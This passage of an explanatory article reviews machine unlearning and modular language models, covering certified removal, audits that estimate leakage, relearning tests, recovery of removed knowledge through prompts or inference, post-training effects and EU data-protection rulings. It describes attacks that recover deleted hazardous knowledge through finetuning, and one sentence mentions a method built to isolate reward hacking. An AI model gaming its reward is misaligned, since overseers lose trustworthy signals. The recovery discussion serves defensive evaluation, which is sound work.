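The savings over retraining were modest. On CIFAR-10, a network with about 20,000 weights took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, compared with 18 and 30 for retraining. Both accuracies are poor for this dataset, on which MUNKEY exceeded 92%. In a more realistic test, Koloskova and colleagues froze a network trained on public photographs and removed data only from a small network on top of it. On CIFAR-100, this setup reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

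It is also unclear how much of the original model survives. In one published CIFAR-10 run, each noisy step halves the existing weights and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is larger than a typical weight. After 30 such steps, less than a billionth of each original weight would remain. Koloskova and colleagues suggest that the model recovers quickly because it has kept useful information, but it seems unlikely to have kept much with these settings. The noise may instead provide a better starting point for training than the usual random weights.

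A certificate doesn't require the resulting model to be useful, either. Replacing every model with random numbers would satisfy the definition. The problem gets worse as networks grow, because the noise in every weight adds up. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, from 141 times the noise in a single weight for this small network to about 32,000 times for a network with a billion weights. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up is difficult.

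Removable modules could make certified removal more practical because fewer weights would need noise. For example, an operator could delete a departing owner's expert from FlexOlmo and apply certified removal only to the jointly tuned router, which has fewer than a million weights. Nobody has reported trying this with any of the eight designs.

### What a failed attack shows

A company without a certificate can still test its model by trying to detect the deleted data. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used such a test to measure ε in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images. In each run, they trained a network on the retain set and a random half of these images, then applied an unlearning method to that half. An auditor who knew the network's initial weights and the order of the data examined the resulting network. The auditor guessed which 1,500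 images were most likely to have been in the training set and which 1,500 were least likely, and made no guess about the other 1,500. The more guesses are right, the larger ε must be.

The audit produced a lower bound of 142.5 for a method whose certificate assumes a convex loss. The network's loss wasn't convex, so the guarantee didn't apply, as the audit clearly showed. A simpler check would also have raised suspicion, because the network classified 67% of the deleted images correctly but only 51% of the test images.

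The bound covers all 2,250 deleted images together, which comes to about 0.06 per image if spread evenly. It could therefore hold even if no outcome were more than about 7% more likely with a given image than without it. The audit shows that the method failed for the group, but not that an attacker could identify a particular member.

Low accuracy on the forget set is even weaker evidence of removal. In another experiment, most of the deleted images came from classes that weren't in the retain set. After ordinary finetuning on the retain set, the network classified only about 2.5% of the deleted images correctly, but the audit still produced a bound of 84.

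An audit that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the data is gone. For Koloskova and colleagues' certified method, the bound stayed near zero even when the target ε was 100,000, so high that the guarantee means practically nothing. Either the method removed far more than its proof required, or the audit was too weak to detect what remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to find out which by using simpler problems. On a convex problem, the better of two audits gave a bound of about 2.5 for a method certified at ε = 10, so the audit can be quite loose even when the mathematics is easy. An older kind of audit returns zero after ten runs even if it makes no mistakes, because ten runs are too few.

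The audit also requires training and unlearning dozens of times, which is impractical for a large language model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. That test would be easier to run, but it can't show that nothing remains in the weights.

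Average losses have a similar weakness, because a model can get worse at a subject in very different ways. When Roland and colleagues switched off a GRAM module, most of the increase in loss came from a small number of specialised words, which they took as a sign that the module held the specialised knowledge. Shilov and colleagues had been reassured about SGTM by the opposite pattern, moderately higher losses on many words. Both readings are reasonable, but neither pattern shows whether the model could still help someone carry out a dangerous experiment.

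### What relearning tests leave open

Finetuning is a more demanding test than measuring the loss, but the result depends on the training data. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a version of the test that distinguishes recovery from new learning. They finetuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

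Suppose 100 people's birthdays are meant to have been removed from a model. A tester finetunes the model on 80 of them and asks it for the other 20. If it gets most of those 20 right, they must have remained in its weights, because a model without them could only guess.

The relearning tests on GRAM are harder to interpret, because the loss on new virology papers can also fall when a model learns only their vocabulary and style. Comparing the model with a filtered one corrects for this, but a company that trained a single large model with removable modules would have no filtered model of the same size, since the modules are meant to make training one unnecessary. It would have to extrapolate from smaller models.

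The length of the test also matters. SGTM's lead over the strict filter lasted only about 100 steps, so a shorter test would have ranked the two differently. Roland and colleagues describe their fixed budget as a model of a limited attacker. Passing such a test is evidence only that the tested attack needs at least that budget to recover what was removed.

### Supplying or inferring what was removed

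An attacker may not need to change the weights. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov et al., 2024) argues that a model can regain forgotten knowledge from its prompt. If a model understands the general concepts, a user can define the missing one and ask it to reason from there. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, for example, could use hazardous information when it was in the prompt. No design that only removes knowledge from weights can prevent this, and *UnUnlearning* concludes that developers still need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

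Users can supply removed information again in a prompt, and how much this matters depends on why it was removed. A woman who wants her medical record erased from a model can't fault the model if another user types in the same details. But a developer worried about biological weapons would still consider this a risk, especially if the model can search the web for the missing papers. The models in the GRAM, SGTM and NULLs experiments had no search tools, so the results don't show how much protection would remain if they did.

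Models can also infer missing facts. Suppose a developer deletes every document that states a politician's birth year, but other documents mention that she was 30 when she entered parliament in 2008. The model can still work out that she was born in about 1978. A model retrained without the deleted documents could do the same, so this isn't a failure by the usual standard, and NULLs is designed to keep such facts. But the politician may still be disappointed, and a capable model could use the same kind of inference to reconstruct a missing step in a dangerous procedure. As models get better at reasoning, matching a retrained model will probably provide less protection against misuse.

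### Capabilities that overlap

A model can infer removed knowledge most easily when it has kept most of the relevant subject. Suppose making a vaccine requires techniques A, B and C, and enhancing a virus requires B, C and D. Removing D restricts virus enhancement without affecting vaccine work. But if enhancing a virus requires only B and C, removing either one also affects vaccine work. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may then be impossible with any method.

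Switching off GRAM's cybersecurity module, for example, left most of the ability in place. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found signs of the same difficulty with images. The convex-loss method had a bound of 142.5 when the deleted and retained images came from the same classes, but only 10 when the classes were mostly different. With gradient ascent and ordinary finetuning, however, the bound was slightly higher when the classes were different.

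The best reply is GRAM's access control, which doesn't need a single boundary that suits everyone. The virology module can include what vaccine researchers need, as long as they are among the approved users. Everyone else gets a somewhat less useful model, and someone has to decide whom to approve. If the developer publishes the weights, it still has to choose one version for everyone.

### Training after the separation

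Companies rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. They first train it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning, and may also train it on text written by other models. These later stages could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. No one has published an experiment that tests removal after a model with removable pretraining modules has gone through a full commercial training process.

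It is probably safest to delete the module first and then teach the remaining model to follow instructions. Any virology the model learns after the deletion would have to come from the later training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that finetuning their filtered models on Wikipedia didn't raise the models' scores on dangerous questions, which is encouraging. But the developer would need to repeat the later training for every version of the model.

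Training the full model once and deleting modules afterwards takes less compute but is riskier. An example that explains how a virus enters a cell could teach virology to the core. Even harmless examples could make the core depend on a module that happens to be active. The developer could keep masking gradients during this stage, but would then need a subject label for every conversation. Reinforcement learning makes labelling harder, because the model writes its own answers and may bring up virology when asked about something else. GRAFT shows that routing can work during reinforcement learning, but it was built to isolate reward hacking, and nobody has tested whether it would also keep apart the subjects learned in pretraining.

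Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, could undo the separation or reinforce it. If all the teacher's modules are on, the student may learn virology in ordinary weights that no one can remove as a unit. Deleting the virology module first leaves the teacher with less virology to pass on. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* found that training a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one made the removal harder to reverse. This might also work for an ablated GRAM model, but it would require training a second network.

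Synthetic text carries a similar risk. A developer might ask the full model to write millions of practice questions and then train a restricted version on them. Questions about virology would need the same labels as the original papers, but a classifier built for scientific papers might miss them because they look different. None of the experiments covers this case either.

### Requests that don't match a module

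All these designs require someone to predict what people will later want to remove. SISA and MUNKEY need the least foresight, because they can remove any single record. In SGTM, GRAM and DEMix, the developer chooses a few subjects before training, and in NULLs, the developer chooses a list of sources. If a developer reserves modules for virology and cybersecurity and later discovers that the model is dangerously good at manipulating people, the developer has no manipulation module to delete.

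When a request covers only part of a module's training data, the operator can retrain the module without that data instead of deleting the whole module. This takes fairly little compute with FlexOlmo, where replacing one expert requires just under 4% of the roughly 1.35 trillion tokens used to train the public model and all seven experts. A hospital that received a request every week would probably handle them in batches or divide its expert's training data into shards.

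A removal request can also involve several modules. If three hospitals trained on a patient's records, all three have to retrain their experts, and they may not know that the others hold her records. When the information is in the shared weights, retraining or deleting a module doesn't remove it. The operator has to apply unlearning after training, filter certain outputs, or leave the data out of the next model.

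Smaller categories give a developer more flexibility, because they can switch off several small modules together but not half of a large one. Roland and colleagues' experiment with up to 20 topics of children's stories suggests that using more categories need not do much harm. The core score stayed at about 0.88 as the number of topics grew, though removal became slightly less complete. However, stories with neat topic labels are an easy case, and a large company might receive far more than 20 requests.

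### What the law requires

Most of this research treats a model retrained without the data to be removed as the ideal, but data-protection law doesn't define erasure in those terms. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national data-protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if someone using any means reasonably likely to be used would be very unlikely to extract a person's data from the weights or obtain it through queries.

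This test has to hold for each person in the training data, so a good average score isn't enough. A company with a memorization-sink model could show that the model's loss on repeated text had risen, but a regulator could still ask whether the model recites one patient's record. The Opinion mentions resistance to membership inference and extraction attacks as relevant evidence, but it doesn't set a value for ε or specify a relearning test.

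Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data in their weights, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs. A company might then satisfy a request by blocking the relevant answers, whereas under the Board's view it may have to change the weights.

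The Board also considered models developed with unlawfully processed data. Authorities can impose a fine, order the company to erase part of the dataset or, in serious cases, order it to erase the model itself. A company that could delete one module and show that the other weights never trained on the disputed data would have a good argument for a lighter measure. The argument would be stronger for FlexOlmo than for GRAM or NULLs, in which shared weights also learn from removable text. Switching a module off while keeping a copy would be harder to defend as erasure, because the company would still hold what the module learned. The Opinion doesn't address modular models directly, so an authority or a court would have to decide these questions.

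No widely used language model is publicly known to have removable parts of this kind in its pretrained weights. Many commercial chatbots search a collection of documents that the operator can edit, but deleting a document doesn't change the underlying model. Ai2 has released FlexOlmo, but only with simulated data owners. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Data filtering is already in wider use, and Shilov and colleagues cite OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that have adopted it.
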